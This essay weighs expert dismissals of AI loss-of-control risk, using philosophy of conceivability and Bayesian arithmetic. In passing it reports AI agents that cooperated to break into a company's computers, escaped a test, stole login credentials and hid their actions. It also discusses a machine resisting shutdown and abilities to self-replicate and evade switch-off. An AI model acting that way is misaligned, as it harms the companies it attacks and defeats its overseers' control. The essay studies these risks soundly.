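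In *An Enquiry Concerning Human Understanding*, Hume told of an Indian prince who refused to believe the first reports of frost. Hume thought the prince reasoned well, because frost was unlike anything he had seen and he was entitled to demand strong testimony. But the prince, as Hume added, had no experience of how water behaves in cold climates, so he would have had no good reason to be certain that the reports were false.

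A sceptic who has worked with obedient software for thirty years is in a similar position. That experience is good evidence about similar software, but weaker evidence about systems that can plan for weeks and find flaws their designers missed. How much weaker depends on whether greater capability changes the behaviour of software as much as cold changes that of water.

### Mill against Whewell and Spencer

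William Whewell, a Cambridge philosopher and historian of science, wrote in 1840 that we can't conceive the opposite of a necessary truth, even if we try. He counted geometry and some laws of physics among these truths. John Stuart Mill answered in *A System of Logic* (1843) that what people can conceive depends largely on their habits. If two things have always gone together in our experience, we find it hard to separate them in thought, even if they could occur separately.

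One of Mill's examples was the antipodes, the places on the opposite side of the Earth. Educated people were once unable to believe that anyone could live there, because they could not conceive of gravity pulling in what seemed the wrong direction. In the fourth century, the Christian writer Lactantius mocked the idea of a place where crops grow downwards and rain falls upwards.

Mill's other example was action at a distance. Followers of Descartes rejected Newton's theory of gravity because they could not conceive of a body acting where it is not. Newton himself thought it absurd that one body could act on another across empty space. By Mill's time, scientists accepted the idea without difficulty.

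The critics in this example were partly right, though Mill could not have known it. In Einstein's theory of gravity, published in 1915, changes in gravity travel at the speed of light instead of acting instantly across a distance. But the critics used their suspicion to reject a theory that predicted the movements of the planets extremely well.

Whewell replied that people have to learn to form clear ideas. Someone who thinks "down" is the same direction everywhere will expect people in Australia to fall off the Earth, until they understand that "down" means towards the Earth's centre. On this view, the mistakes of people with confused ideas don't discredit the judgement of people with clear ones. That is reasonable, but people often can't tell which group they belong to. Lactantius taught rhetoric and was among the best-educated people of his day, and he thought his idea of "down" was perfectly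 clear.

The philosopher Herbert Spencer went further than Whewell and made the inconceivability of a denial his general test of truth. In reply to Mill, he distinguished the inconceivable from the unbelievable. People in his day wouldn't have believed that a cannonball fired from England could reach America, but they could picture it, whereas nobody can picture a triangle with one side as long as the other two put together. Spencer thought that Mill's examples came from people applying the test to questions too complex for it. He also argued that occasional misuse doesn't make a test worthless, just as mistakes in addition don't discredit arithmetic.

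Spencer's best argument was that nobody can reason without the inconceivability test. If all humans are mortal and Socrates is human, we accept that Socrates is mortal because we can't conceive of the premises being true and the conclusion false. Mill had to rely on inferences like this even to argue against Spencer.

Spencer also thought that our inability to conceive of something may reflect more experience than anyone could list. An argument that the Flemish engineer Simon Stevin published in 1586 supports this. Stevin imagined a loop of evenly spaced balls draped over a triangular wedge, with one slope twice as long as the other. Four balls rest on the long slope, two rest on the short one, and the others hang symmetrically below. If the four outweighed the two, the loop would slide round. But each ball would then take the place of the next, leaving the arrangement as it was, so the loop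 would slide for ever. Stevin found this absurd and concluded that the four balls must balance the two. This gave him the correct law for weights on a slope more than 250 years before physicists established the conservation of energy.

In later editions of his book, Mill answered that if inconceivability matters because it sums up experience, we should examine the experience directly. Even uniform experience can mislead, and being unable to conceive something is an unreliable sign that one's experience has been uniform. This answers Spencer's point about experience well, but not his point about logic. In a simple step of reasoning, people do have to trust their inability to conceive otherwise.

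Spencer's defence doesn't help someone who dismisses loss of control, because the question is far more complex than one about the sides of a triangle. Millions of people have also pictured an AI takeover because they have seen one in a film, so by Spencer's distinction a takeover is at most unbelievable. A sceptic can still have good reasons for disbelief, but they have to come from what we know about machines, companies and governments.

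### Failing to see how and seeing that it could not

In 1993 the philosopher Stephen Yablo distinguished failing to find something conceivable from finding it inconceivable. You find it conceivable if you can imagine a situation in which, as far as you can tell, it happens. You find it inconceivable if every situation you can imagine seems to be one in which it doesn't happen. If neither is true, the question is undecided for you.

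If someone asks you for two even numbers that add up to an odd number, you can't think of any, and you can see why none exist. Each even number divides into pairs with nothing left over, so their sum does too. If they ask for four positive whole numbers whose fifth powers add up to another fifth power, you probably can't think of any either, but you don't know of anything that rules them out. In the eighteenth century, Leonhard Euler conjectured that no such numbers exist. In 1966, Lander and Parkin used a computer to find that 27⁵ + 84⁵ + 110⁵ + 133⁵ = 144⁵.

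Das said he had not seen a compelling argument for how a disaster could happen. Taken literally, this leaves open whether one could. Saying that every scenario he could imagine runs into an obstacle that stops it would be a much stronger claim. People easily slide from the weaker claim to the stronger one in conversation, so a listener should ask which obstacle the expert has in mind.

Chalmers distinguishes what seems conceivable at first glance from what remains conceivable after ideal reflection. A false mathematical statement may seem conceivable until someone finds the proof that rules it out. Fischer and Leon, in *The Modal-Knowno Problem*, discuss a bar of iron floating in water, which is easy to picture. But making the bar float would require changing its density, and therefore the spacing of its atoms or the atoms themselves. As we examine these changes more closely, being able to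 picture the bar floating becomes weaker evidence that it could float.

Something can also seem inconceivable at first and turn out not to be. Many people can't initially see how a machine without a survival instinct could resist being switched off, but Russell's example of a coffee-fetching robot shows that it could have a reason to. The argument requires only a little arithmetic and contains no new information about any real machine.

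Nobody can be sure of having reached ideal reflection. Chalmers counts a judgement as ideal if no better reasoning could overturn it. He avoids defining it as what a perfect reasoner would think, because for every possible reasoner there may be a better one. We can't check whether a judgement about something as complicated as loss of control meets that standard, but we can ask how much reflection an expert has done. A verdict reached after 80 hours of argument with informed opponents deserves more respect than a remark in an interview.

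### Why imagination is less reliable far from everyday life

The philosopher Peter van Inwagen compares many judgements about what is possible to judging distance by eye. We can often tell fairly accurately how far away a mountain is just by looking at it, he writes in a passage McIntosh quotes in *A Defense of Modal Appearances* (2020). But *Precis of Van Inwagen's "Modal Epistemology"* (2021), a summary of his 1998 article, explains that people once judged the distance of the Sun and stars the same way and were badly wrong. Van Inwagen thinks we similarly know that a table could have stood two feet to the left, but don't know whether a perfect being or a disembodied soul is possible.

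One of van Inwagen's examples is a three-inch-thick sheet of transparent iron. You might imagine a scientist accepting a Nobel Prize for inventing it and holding up something that looks like glass, but the scientist in that scene could just as well be playing a joke or committing a fraud. In a passage that Strohminger and Yli-Vakkuri quote in *Moderate Modal Skepticism*, van Inwagen says that to imagine transparent iron itself, you would have to imagine its structure in the kind of detail that physicists use to explain superconductivity. Visser (2019) quotes him as saying that philosophers who think they can conceive of it "are fooling themselves".

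Van Inwagen also explains why philosophers overlook this. They constantly make claims about remote possibilities and rarely challenge each other, so they all become more confident than the evidence warrants. The same could happen in either camp of the AI dispute.

Strohminger and Yli-Vakkuri think that his argument fails as it stands. It assumes that we learn what is possible by imagining whole possible worlds, but they point out that it is far from obvious that such worlds exist. The demand for detail also seems too strict, since nobody imagines every atom of the table when judging that it could have stood elsewhere. But after trying other ways to support his view, they defend a weaker version that still supports his advice to distrust arguments that depend on remote possibilities.

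Van Inwagen's doubts apply to sceptics and concerned experts alike, because he denies that we can know either what is possible or what is *necessary* in remote matters. On his view, we can't learn by imagination whether a superintelligence could take over the world. But he accepts that whatever has happened is possible, and parts of the question are no longer remote. Since July 2026, we have known from an actual case that AI agents can cooperate to break into a company's computers.

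Daniel Dennett, a philosopher who wrote mainly about consciousness, accused his colleagues of mistaking their failure to imagine something for proof that it is impossible. In 1991 he named this mistake Philosophers' Syndrome. For instance, some people can't imagine how brain activity could amount to conscious experience, and conclude that it couldn't. Dennett thought this failure showed only the limits of their imagination.

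Dennett also thought that people sometimes imagine less than they believe they do. Some philosophers say they can conceive of zombies, creatures that behave exactly like conscious people but have no experiences. To behave like us, a zombie would have to talk about its mind as we do, and it could have beliefs about its own beliefs. Dennett thought that people forget this when they picture a zombie, and that this "persistent mis-imagination" makes zombies seem less preposterous than they are.

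Critics say Dennett too readily ignores obvious intuitions about our own experience when they conflict with his scientific outlook, and Williams and Barwich, in *Science as Intuition Pump*, see some truth in the complaint. A broader problem is that anyone can accuse an opponent of lacking imagination, as the inventor of a perpetual-motion machine can accuse every physicist who turns him away. To decide whether the physicist has a real insight, we have to look at her reasons.

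### When inconceivability carries weight

A physicist who says that nobody can build a perpetual-motion machine has good reasons. Suppose an inventor claims that a wheel driven by shifting weights will turn forever and light a 100-watt bulb. After a year the wheel would be in the same state as when it started, yet it would have supplied about three billion joules of energy from nowhere. The physicist knows how wheels and weights work, and she can name the law the machine would break, the conservation of energy. She also knows that inventors have spent centuries looking for a way round that law. By 1775 the French Academy of Sciences had seen so many such machines that it stopped examining them.

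An expert's inability to conceive of something is strong evidence that it can't happen when the expert knows the mechanism, has searched for ways round the obstacle (or knows the results of other people's searches), and can name the law or constraint that the event would violate. The statement "I cannot see how software could do that" doesn't by itself show that any of these conditions is met. The speaker may know a great deal about how software works but hasn't said what would prevent the event or how hard anyone has looked for a way it could happen.

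Some claims about software meet the conditions. A random 128-bit encryption key has about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible values, so a machine that tried a trillion a second would need, on average, about five billion billion years to find the right one. An expert can therefore be very confident that no AI will get into a system by trying keys until one works. But an intruder could steal the key or trick someone into handing it over. The agents that attacked Hugging Face also compromised login credentials, and the size of an encryption key doesn't prevent that.

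| Claim | What would prevent the event | What remains possible |
|---|---|---|
| No wheel can do work for ever without a source of energy | Conservation of energy | Nothing, unless the law is wrong |
| No AI will find a random 128-bit key by trying keys one by one | The number of possible keys | Stealing the key |
| A solid bar of iron can't float in water | Its density | An iron ship, which floats because its hull encloses air |
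| No AI could run for decades without human help, using today's machines | Chips need power, repairs and replacement | Human helpers, willing or deceived |
| "I cannot see how software could do that" | Not stated | Every way of doing it |

Failing to find something is strong evidence that it doesn't exist only if the search would probably have found it. Mathematicians had almost two centuries to find an exception to Euler's conjecture, but without computers they could test relatively few numbers. People looking for ways an AI might escape control may also overlook methods that a more capable system would find. Arguments based on physical laws don't have this weakness, because even an extremely intelligent machine can't get round the conservation of energy.

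These conditions are demanding, and people reasonably reject many claims without meeting them. You can doubt that a stranger will give you a million dollars tomorrow because such things almost never happen, without appealing to a law of nature. A sceptic can likewise argue from experience, as Mill recommended, by citing the long record of new technologies that people kept under control. This argument supports a low probability but not impossibility, and its strength depends on how closely the earlier technologies resemble advanced AI.

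### Why an imaginable takeover may still not be practical

Being able to imagine a catastrophe is also weaker evidence that it could happen than concerned experts sometimes assume. Teller could easily imagine a nuclear bomb setting fire to the atmosphere, but calculations showed that the fire could not sustain itself. Most people can follow the story of the machine that turns the Earth into paper clips, but that shows at most that the story makes sense. It doesn't show that anyone could build such a machine or that it could defeat those who tried to stop it.

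*Precis of Van Inwagen's "Modal Epistemology"* retells van Inwagen's analogy for this gap. A map marks some islands as uninhabitable but doesn't claim to mark all of them, so a sailor who found an unmarked island would be foolish to assume that people could live there. It would be just as foolish to assume that an AI takeover is possible because no known law forbids it.

Concerned experts can also imagine evidence of a takeover without imagining the takeover itself. The person who pictures a prize ceremony and thinks he has pictured transparent iron makes the same mistake. Suppose you picture a newsreader announcing that AI systems have overthrown a government. That scene could occur without an overthrow, because the newsreader could be mistaken or the video could be fake. To imagine the overthrow itself, you would have to fill in how the systems got their access, why the soldiers obeyed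 them, who kept the data centres supplied with electricity, and what happened when somebody tried to cut the power.

Chalmers calls something negatively conceivable if we can't rule it out by reasoning alone, and positively conceivable if we can coherently imagine a situation where it is true. When Soares says a superintelligent AI would find a method no human has thought of, the method is conceivable only in the negative sense. That makes a confident denial look rash, but it isn't evidence that the method exists. The same is true of undiscovered safeguards.

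Experts can show that parts of what they fear are possible in practice by demonstrating them. The July attack showed that an AI can escape a closed test, but not that it can keep its hardware running while people try to switch it off.

A precaution can be sensible even if the danger isn't practically possible, because people often have to act before they know what is possible. In *Problems for a Modal Epistemology*, Hanrahan describes how she sometimes pictures a cyclist just beyond a tight bend on her drive home, and slows down. This is sensible because cyclists do use such roads and slowing down delays her by only a few seconds. If she pictured a grand piano in the road just as vividly, she would have much less reason to slow down.

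## How to turn an expert's dismissal into a probability

Someone who hears an expert dismiss loss of control still has to decide how much caution is justified. That decision depends on how likely they think loss of control is, even if they never put a number on it. There are two simple ways to estimate a rough probability, one for an expert who gives only a verdict and one for an expert who gives an argument. Some critics think any such number is meaningless, so their objection comes first.

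### The case against using numbers

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), Narayanan and Kapoor make the fullest case against basing policy on these probabilities. They argue that a forecaster can justify a probability to a skeptic in only three ways, and that all three fail for existential risk from AI.

A forecaster can start from past frequencies, as an insurer does when it estimates a driver's risk from the records of similar drivers. For AI, people have tried using animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people. Narayanan and Kapoor think we can't learn from any of these whether anyone will build a superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

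A forecaster can also use a well-tested theory. Nobody has watched an asteroid end a civilisation, but astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate to large ones. That works because asteroids are a purely physical system, but the future of AI depends on inventions and governments, and nobody has a reliable model of those.

Finally, a forecaster can point to a good record. Narayanan and Kapoor respond with a thought experiment about two forecasters who know the true probability of every event. One always reports it, while the other never goes below 1%, so they overstate a one-in-a-million risk ten-thousandfold. We would need about a hundred million forecasts to be 95% sure that the first forecaster would score better under one common scoring rule, and about a trillion under the Brier score. No real record is long enough to show whether a person who says 1% should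 have said one in a million.

Narayanan and Kapoor call the numbers that remain "feelings dressed up as numbers", and doubt that averaging them helps, because the forecasters may share biases. They add that people interpret the same figure very differently. Lina Khan, then head of the US Federal Trade Commission, considered herself an optimist because she put the chance of doom at only 15%. Narayanan and Kapoor would call someone an optimist only at a figure about a thousand times lower.

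Khlaaf's demand that scientific claims be falsifiable leads to a similar complaint. According to Scripps News, Evan Hubinger of Anthropic put the chance of human extinction from AI within ten years at more than 10%. Human survival to 2036 would be consistent with that estimate, and extinction would leave no one to check it.

### How much of the objection survives

People have to act whether or not they have good numbers. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), which compares warnings about AI with the engineers' warnings before the Challenger disaster, points out that doing nothing is also a choice. Suppose a safeguard costs $1 billion and would halve the chance of a loss of control that would do $10 trillion of damage. On a simple cost-benefit comparison, it is worth buying if that chance is above 0.02%. A government that refuses because the risk is "negligible" is acting as if the chance were below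 0.02%, though it has no better reference class or theory than anyone else.

A reader commenting on Narayanan and Kapoor's essay asked how, if the risk is so hard to estimate, they can be confident that restricting AI development is unnecessary and would probably increase the risk. Narayanan and Kapoor say in a footnote that the burden of proof falls on whoever wants to restrict people's freedom. That is a reasonable political principle, but it isn't evidence that the risk is low.

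Forecasters can be more honest about their uncertainty by giving a range. In *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, Bates calculates a best estimate of 1.6% for a catastrophe from out-of-control AGI, but prefers to say that the risk is more likely than not to be below 3%. A range stops readers from mistaking 1.6% for a measurement, but it doesn't improve the inputs.

Forecasters can also partly meet Khlaaf's demand by making predictions that people can check sooner. Narayanan and Kapoor accept such forecasts, for example of when AI will reach a certain level on a realistic test. But the 2022 tournament suggests that a good record on such questions doesn't validate a forecast of catastrophe.

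So the critics are right that nobody should treat a figure for loss of control, or the median of a survey, as a measurement. Another reader of the essay raised a problem that giving a range doesn't solve. If astronomers found an asteroid heading for Earth, people would try to deflect it, so the chance of an impact might be close to zero. Cancelling the deflection programme because of that low figure would be a mistake, since the figure depends on the programme. A sceptic who says 0.1% may similarly be assuming that companies and governments will take precautions, and in that case the figure isn't a reason to skip them.

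The arithmetic is still useful because it shows what a person must believe to reach a given conclusion. All the inputs in the next three sections are invented.

### When the expert gives only a verdict

Suppose an expert tells an interviewer that loss of control will not happen, and gives no reason an outsider could assess. Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a probability on new evidence, needs three inputs: the listener's probability before hearing the expert, called the prior; how often an expert like this would dismiss the danger if it were not coming; and how often they would dismiss it if it were.

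Suppose the prior probability of a loss of control is 10%, so that it happens in 100 of 1,000 equally likely futures. If the expert would dismiss the danger in 90% of the 900 safe futures and 60% of the 100 bad ones, we would hear a dismissal in 810 safe futures and 60 bad ones. Hearing a dismissal therefore lowers the probability of a loss of control from 10% to 60/870, or 6.9%.

A better-placed expert might dismiss the danger in 95% of the safe futures and only 5% of the bad ones. That gives 855 dismissals in safe futures and 5 in bad ones, so the probability of a bad future after a dismissal falls to 0.6%.

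Nearly all of the difference comes from how often the expert would dismiss a real danger. So it matters whether experts have had feedback on similar questions, whether they have studied the case for concern, and what they stand to lose by agreeing with it. If an executive would call AI safe 95% of the time whether or not the danger was real, the listener's estimate stays unchanged at 10%.

An expert's confident dismissal is also better evidence about the near future than about the rest of the century. If AI systems were going to escape control next month, a specialist would probably have noticed warning signs. If it were going to happen in 2060, there might be nothing to notice yet, and most sceptics would still dismiss it today.

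Bayes' rule uses the share of actual events that experts had dismissed, which is easy to confuse with the share of dismissed events that happened. Tetlock's finding that about 15% of the events his political experts dismissed did happen is a figure of the second kind. In the first example above, the correct figure is 60% and the other is 6.9%. It is also a mistake to take the prior from a survey of AI researchers and then lower it because some AI researchers are sceptical, since that counts the sceptics twice.

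By the same rule, hearing no dismissal should raise a listener's estimate of the danger. In the first example, the expert would not dismiss the danger in 90 safe futures and 40 bad ones, so a listener who heard no dismissal should go from 10% to 31%. Someone who is reassured by LeCun's confidence, but would not have become more concerned if he had sounded worried, is not treating his opinion as evidence.

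### When five experts give the same reason

The weaker kind of expert has a 90% chance of dismissing the risk if the future is safe and a 60% chance if it is bad, so a dismissal is 1.5 times as likely in a safe future. Five independent dismissals multiply the odds against a loss of control by 1.5⁵, or about 7.6, which lowers its probability from 10% to 1.4%.

But suppose all five experts rely on the argument that language models can't undo their errors. After the first dismissal, the other four add evidence only because each expert might have spotted a flaw in the argument. Say that each of the four, having heard the earlier dismissals, would agree in 98% of the safe futures and 93% of the bad ones. Their four dismissals then lower the probability only from 6.9% to 5.7%.

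| What the listener hears | Probability of loss of control |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 10% |
| One expert of the weaker kind | 6.9% |
| Five of them, all giving the same reason | 5.7% |
| Five of them, all independent | 1.4% |
| One expert who would rarely miss a real danger | 0.6% |

With these inputs, one expert who would rarely miss a real danger is worth more than five independent experts who often would.

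### When the expert gives an argument

An argument gives the listener something to examine, including the possibility that it is wrong. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that when an expert calculates the probability of a disaster, the result holds only if the argument behind it is sound. To get the probability that matters, we have to add the risk that remains if it isn't:

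P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

Here X is the catastrophe, A means that the argument is sound, and the vertical bar means "given that". In their example, a report puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. The argument looks very solid, so a reader puts the chance that it is flawed at only one in a thousand, and the chance of a catastrophe if it is flawed also at only one in a thousand. The total chance of a catastrophe is then just over one in a million, about a thousand times the report's figure.

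Suppose a sceptic argues that the chance of losing control of AI is 0.1%. A listener is 80% confident that the argument is sound and would put the risk at 5% if it turned out to be flawed. The listener's overall estimate is then 0.001 × 0.8 + 0.05 × 0.2 = 0.0108, or 1.08%. More than nine tenths of that comes from the possibility that the argument is flawed.

| Risk if the argument is sound | Confidence that it is sound | Risk if it is flawed | Total |
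|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 80% | 5% | 1.08% |
| 0.001% | 80% | 5% | 1.00% |
| 0.1% | 99% | 5% | 0.15% |
| 0.1% | 50% | 5% | 2.55% |
| 0.1% | 80% | 0.5% | 0.18% |
| 0.1% | 80% | 20% | 4.08% |

A sceptic who lowers the claimed risk from one in a thousand to one in 100,000 changes the total probability by less than a tenth of a percentage point. Better support for the argument changes it far more. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) describes an extreme case in which Mangano, who helped to write the study of black holes at the Large Hadron Collider, cited probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰ at a conference. No human reasoning is anywhere near that reliable, so the chance of a mistake in the argument matters far more than the figure.

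### How often arguments are flawed

Ord and colleagues looked for evidence of how often serious scientific work goes wrong. One study estimated that between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers would have to be retracted if every journal got as much scrutiny as the best ones. Another found errors in about 11% of the statistical results in a sample from two leading journals, though most were rounding or copying mistakes. In hospitals, where a mistake can kill a patient, staff get the dose wrong about 1% to 2% of the time.

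A calculation can be wrong because of an arithmetic mistake, because the model leaves out something important, or because the underlying theory is wrong. In the nineteenth century, Lord Kelvin calculated from the flow of heat that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old. He could not have included the heat from radioactive decay, because nobody had discovered it.

Even safety assessments have contained errors. An American particle collider had been running for five years when Tegmark and Bostrom noticed that the original analysis of its safety had not allowed for survivorship bias. After correcting for this, they still put the risk below one in a trillion per year, so the conclusion held even though the argument for it was flawed. *Probing the Improbable* also appears to be mistaken in attributing the unexpected yield of Castle Bravo to neglected lithium, an explanation that Bates and Chadwick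 have since rejected.

Those were careful written analyses that other specialists had checked. An argument made in a few sentences of an interview about AI deserves much less than 99% confidence, and even 80% may be too high if the argument depends on how future machines, companies and governments will behave.

The risk if the argument is flawed is the hardest input to choose. It should be the risk the listener would estimate from all the other evidence, without that argument. For a claim that aliens will land next year, that risk would be tiny, because nothing else suggests they are coming. A tiny figure is harder to defend for AI now that agents have escaped a test and hidden what they did, although that evidence doesn't establish 5% either.

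A sceptic can lower the total probability by adding a second argument that doesn't depend on the first. If each argument has an independent 20% chance of being flawed, the chance that both are flawed is 4%. With the other inputs unchanged, the total falls from 1.08% to about 0.3%. Giddings and Mangano did something like this when they assumed that their first reasons not to worry were wrong and looked for another.

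### The same doubt applied to an alarming argument

Doubt about an argument lowers a very high estimate for the same reason it raises a very low one. Suppose a concerned expert gives a five-step argument that people will almost certainly lose control of AI, and the risk is 95% if every step is right. A listener who is 90% confident in each step, given that the earlier ones are right, should give the whole argument a 59% chance of being sound. If the risk is 5% when the argument is flawed, the overall risk is 58%. With 70% confidence in each step, the overall risk is 20%.

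Both results are still alarming. To get down to 1.08% with these inputs, a listener would need to have almost no confidence in the argument and put the risk at no more than about 1% if the argument is flawed. Someone who gives an argument for disaster a one-in-ten chance of being right must accept that the risk is substantial, however weak the argument seems in conversation.

Allowing for error in a sceptic's very low estimate tends to raise it. The true risk could also be lower, but a risk of 0.1% can fall by only a tenth of a percentage point, while it can rise by almost a hundred. Estimates in the middle barely move. Ord and colleagues note that a small chance of error might turn 10% into 10.001%.

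### What evidence should move a sceptic

Experts who give a probability also commit themselves to changing it in response to news. In the 2023 adversarial collaboration, the sceptics and concerned experts looked for cruxes, which are questions that events would settle by 2030 and whose answers would change their forecasts of existential catastrophe. To show how informative a participant's best crux typically was, Rosenberg and colleagues describe an imaginary sceptic who puts the risk at 1% and gives some event a 20% chance of happening by 2030. The sceptic raises the estimate to 3.37% if the event happens and lowers it to 0.41% if it doesn't.

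The sceptic's two possible later estimates, weighted by their probabilities, must average to the current 1%, and they do (0.2 × 3.37% + 0.8 × 0.41%). A sceptic who expected to end up higher on average should already have a higher estimate. On these figures, the event is about three and a half times as likely if a catastrophe is coming as if it isn't. Anyone who says a discovery would be worrying, including concerned experts, should therefore become slightly calmer each year that nobody makes it.

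The strongest crux that could bring the two camps closer was whether, by 31 December 2030, METR or a project with similar aims will conclude that leading AI models can devise effective strategies for copying themselves, effectively acquire resources, and avoid being switched off when operating "in the wild". The median sceptic gave this a 1% chance, and the median concerned expert gave it 25%. The median sceptic would put the risk of existential catastrophe by 2100 at 1% if this happened and 0.1% if it didn't.

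Most of the expected agreement would come from concerned experts becoming less worried if evaluators found nothing by 2030. A few of them would be reassured even by a positive finding, because it would mean that evaluators had caught the danger in time. One sceptic said a positive finding might mean little to him because the abilities might be barely present, the models might do no harm with them, the models might be unable to improve themselves, and people would probably respond by strengthening safeguards. These reasons are fair, and they are more credible because he gave them before the result was known.

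The attack on Hugging Face doesn't appear to meet the terms of the crux, which require an evaluator to conclude that models have all three abilities. The agents acquired login credentials, which is relevant to the second ability, and they hid their actions, but escaping from a test is different from surviving people's attempts to switch them off. METR had earlier concluded that GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an OpenAI model from late 2025, seemed unlikely to pose a danger of rogue replication. Neither that finding nor the older, conflicting studies that Uuk and colleagues reviewed can rule out these abilities in the newest models, so the question was probably still open in late 2026.

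Another of the study's questions is closer to what happened. The question is whether a developer will try to disable or destroy an AI system that cost it at least $10 million, after the system has sought power. Its terms count autonomous hacking as power-seeking. The July agents did hack, but ending a test run may not count as disabling the system. The median sceptic gave such an attempt a 5% chance and would have raised their estimate of the risk only to 0.2% if it happened.

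A sceptic should take an event into account even if it isn't a crux. Suppose someone who puts the risk at 0.1% thinks an attack like July's was twice as likely to happen by 2026 in a world where people are going to lose control of AI as in one where they aren't. That person should now put the risk at about 0.2%. To stay at 0.1%, the sceptic has to think the attack was equally likely either way, and should be able to explain why.

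### When a small probability is worth acting on

Whether the difference between 0.2% and 2% matters depends on the decision. The $1 billion safeguard was worth buying if the risk was above 0.02%. A halt to AI development that cost $1 trillion and also halved the chance of a $10 trillion loss would be worth it only if the risk was above 20%. The probabilities worked out here from dismissals all lie between 0.15% and 6.9%, which is high enough to justify the safeguard but too low to justify the halt. People whose estimates differ by a factor of forty within that range could still agree on both decisions.

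This answers part of Narayanan and Kapoor's objection, because rough numbers are good enough when every estimate in the range leads to the same choice. It also resembles their advice to prefer policies that suit a range of estimates and would help even if the risk were negligible.

In its summary, the Forecasting Research Institute quotes a sceptic in the adversarial collaboration who thought a 1% chance that 60% of humanity would die should prompt the same policy response as a 25% chance, because both were "too damn high".

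The size of the loss matters as much as its probability, and $10 trillion is far too low a figure for human extinction. If we put the loss at $1,000 trillion, the trillion-dollar halt would be worth it at any risk above 0.2%. The threshold falls as the loss grows, and some people value all future generations so highly that it is almost zero.

The worry behind Pascal's mugging is that a large enough payoff can seem to justify acting on a tiny probability. In this thought experiment, a stranger demands your wallet and promises an astronomically large reward in return. You can't be certain that he is lying, so if he names a big enough reward, a simple expected-value calculation favors paying. Narayanan and Kapoor see similar reasoning in parts of the AI safety community, and compare it to Pascal's wager that even a tiny chance of eternal bliss is reason enough to believe in God.

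*Big Bang, Low Bar* answers the Pascal's mugging objection by saying that the probabilities people claim for an AI disaster are very far from tiny. People do claim such probabilities, but a sceptic disputes them. The answer works only for readers whose own estimate, after they have allowed for being wrong, is still something like 1%. A 1% chance of disaster is worth taking seriously without the astronomical stakes that Pascal's mugging relies on. If the estimate were one in a billion, the objection would be justified.

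Ord and colleagues consider whether their method would forbid even dropping a pencil, since nobody can prove that doing so won't destroy the world. They reply that there is no plausible way for a falling pencil to do that, and that *not* dropping it seems just as likely to be fatal, so the two risks cancel out. The stranger's promise fails for a similar reason, since only his word connects the wallet to the reward.

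With AI, some of the links are real, since agents have broken out of a test and better monitoring would make the next escape easier to catch. But the risks of acting don't vanish as they do with the pencil. Narayanan and Kapoor believe that restricting AI development would probably make an existential catastrophe more likely. If they are right, the enormous value of humanity's future is as strong a reason against a halt as it would otherwise be for one. The size of the stake can't settle whether to act, because it multiplies the harm from a bad precaution as well as the harm from having none.
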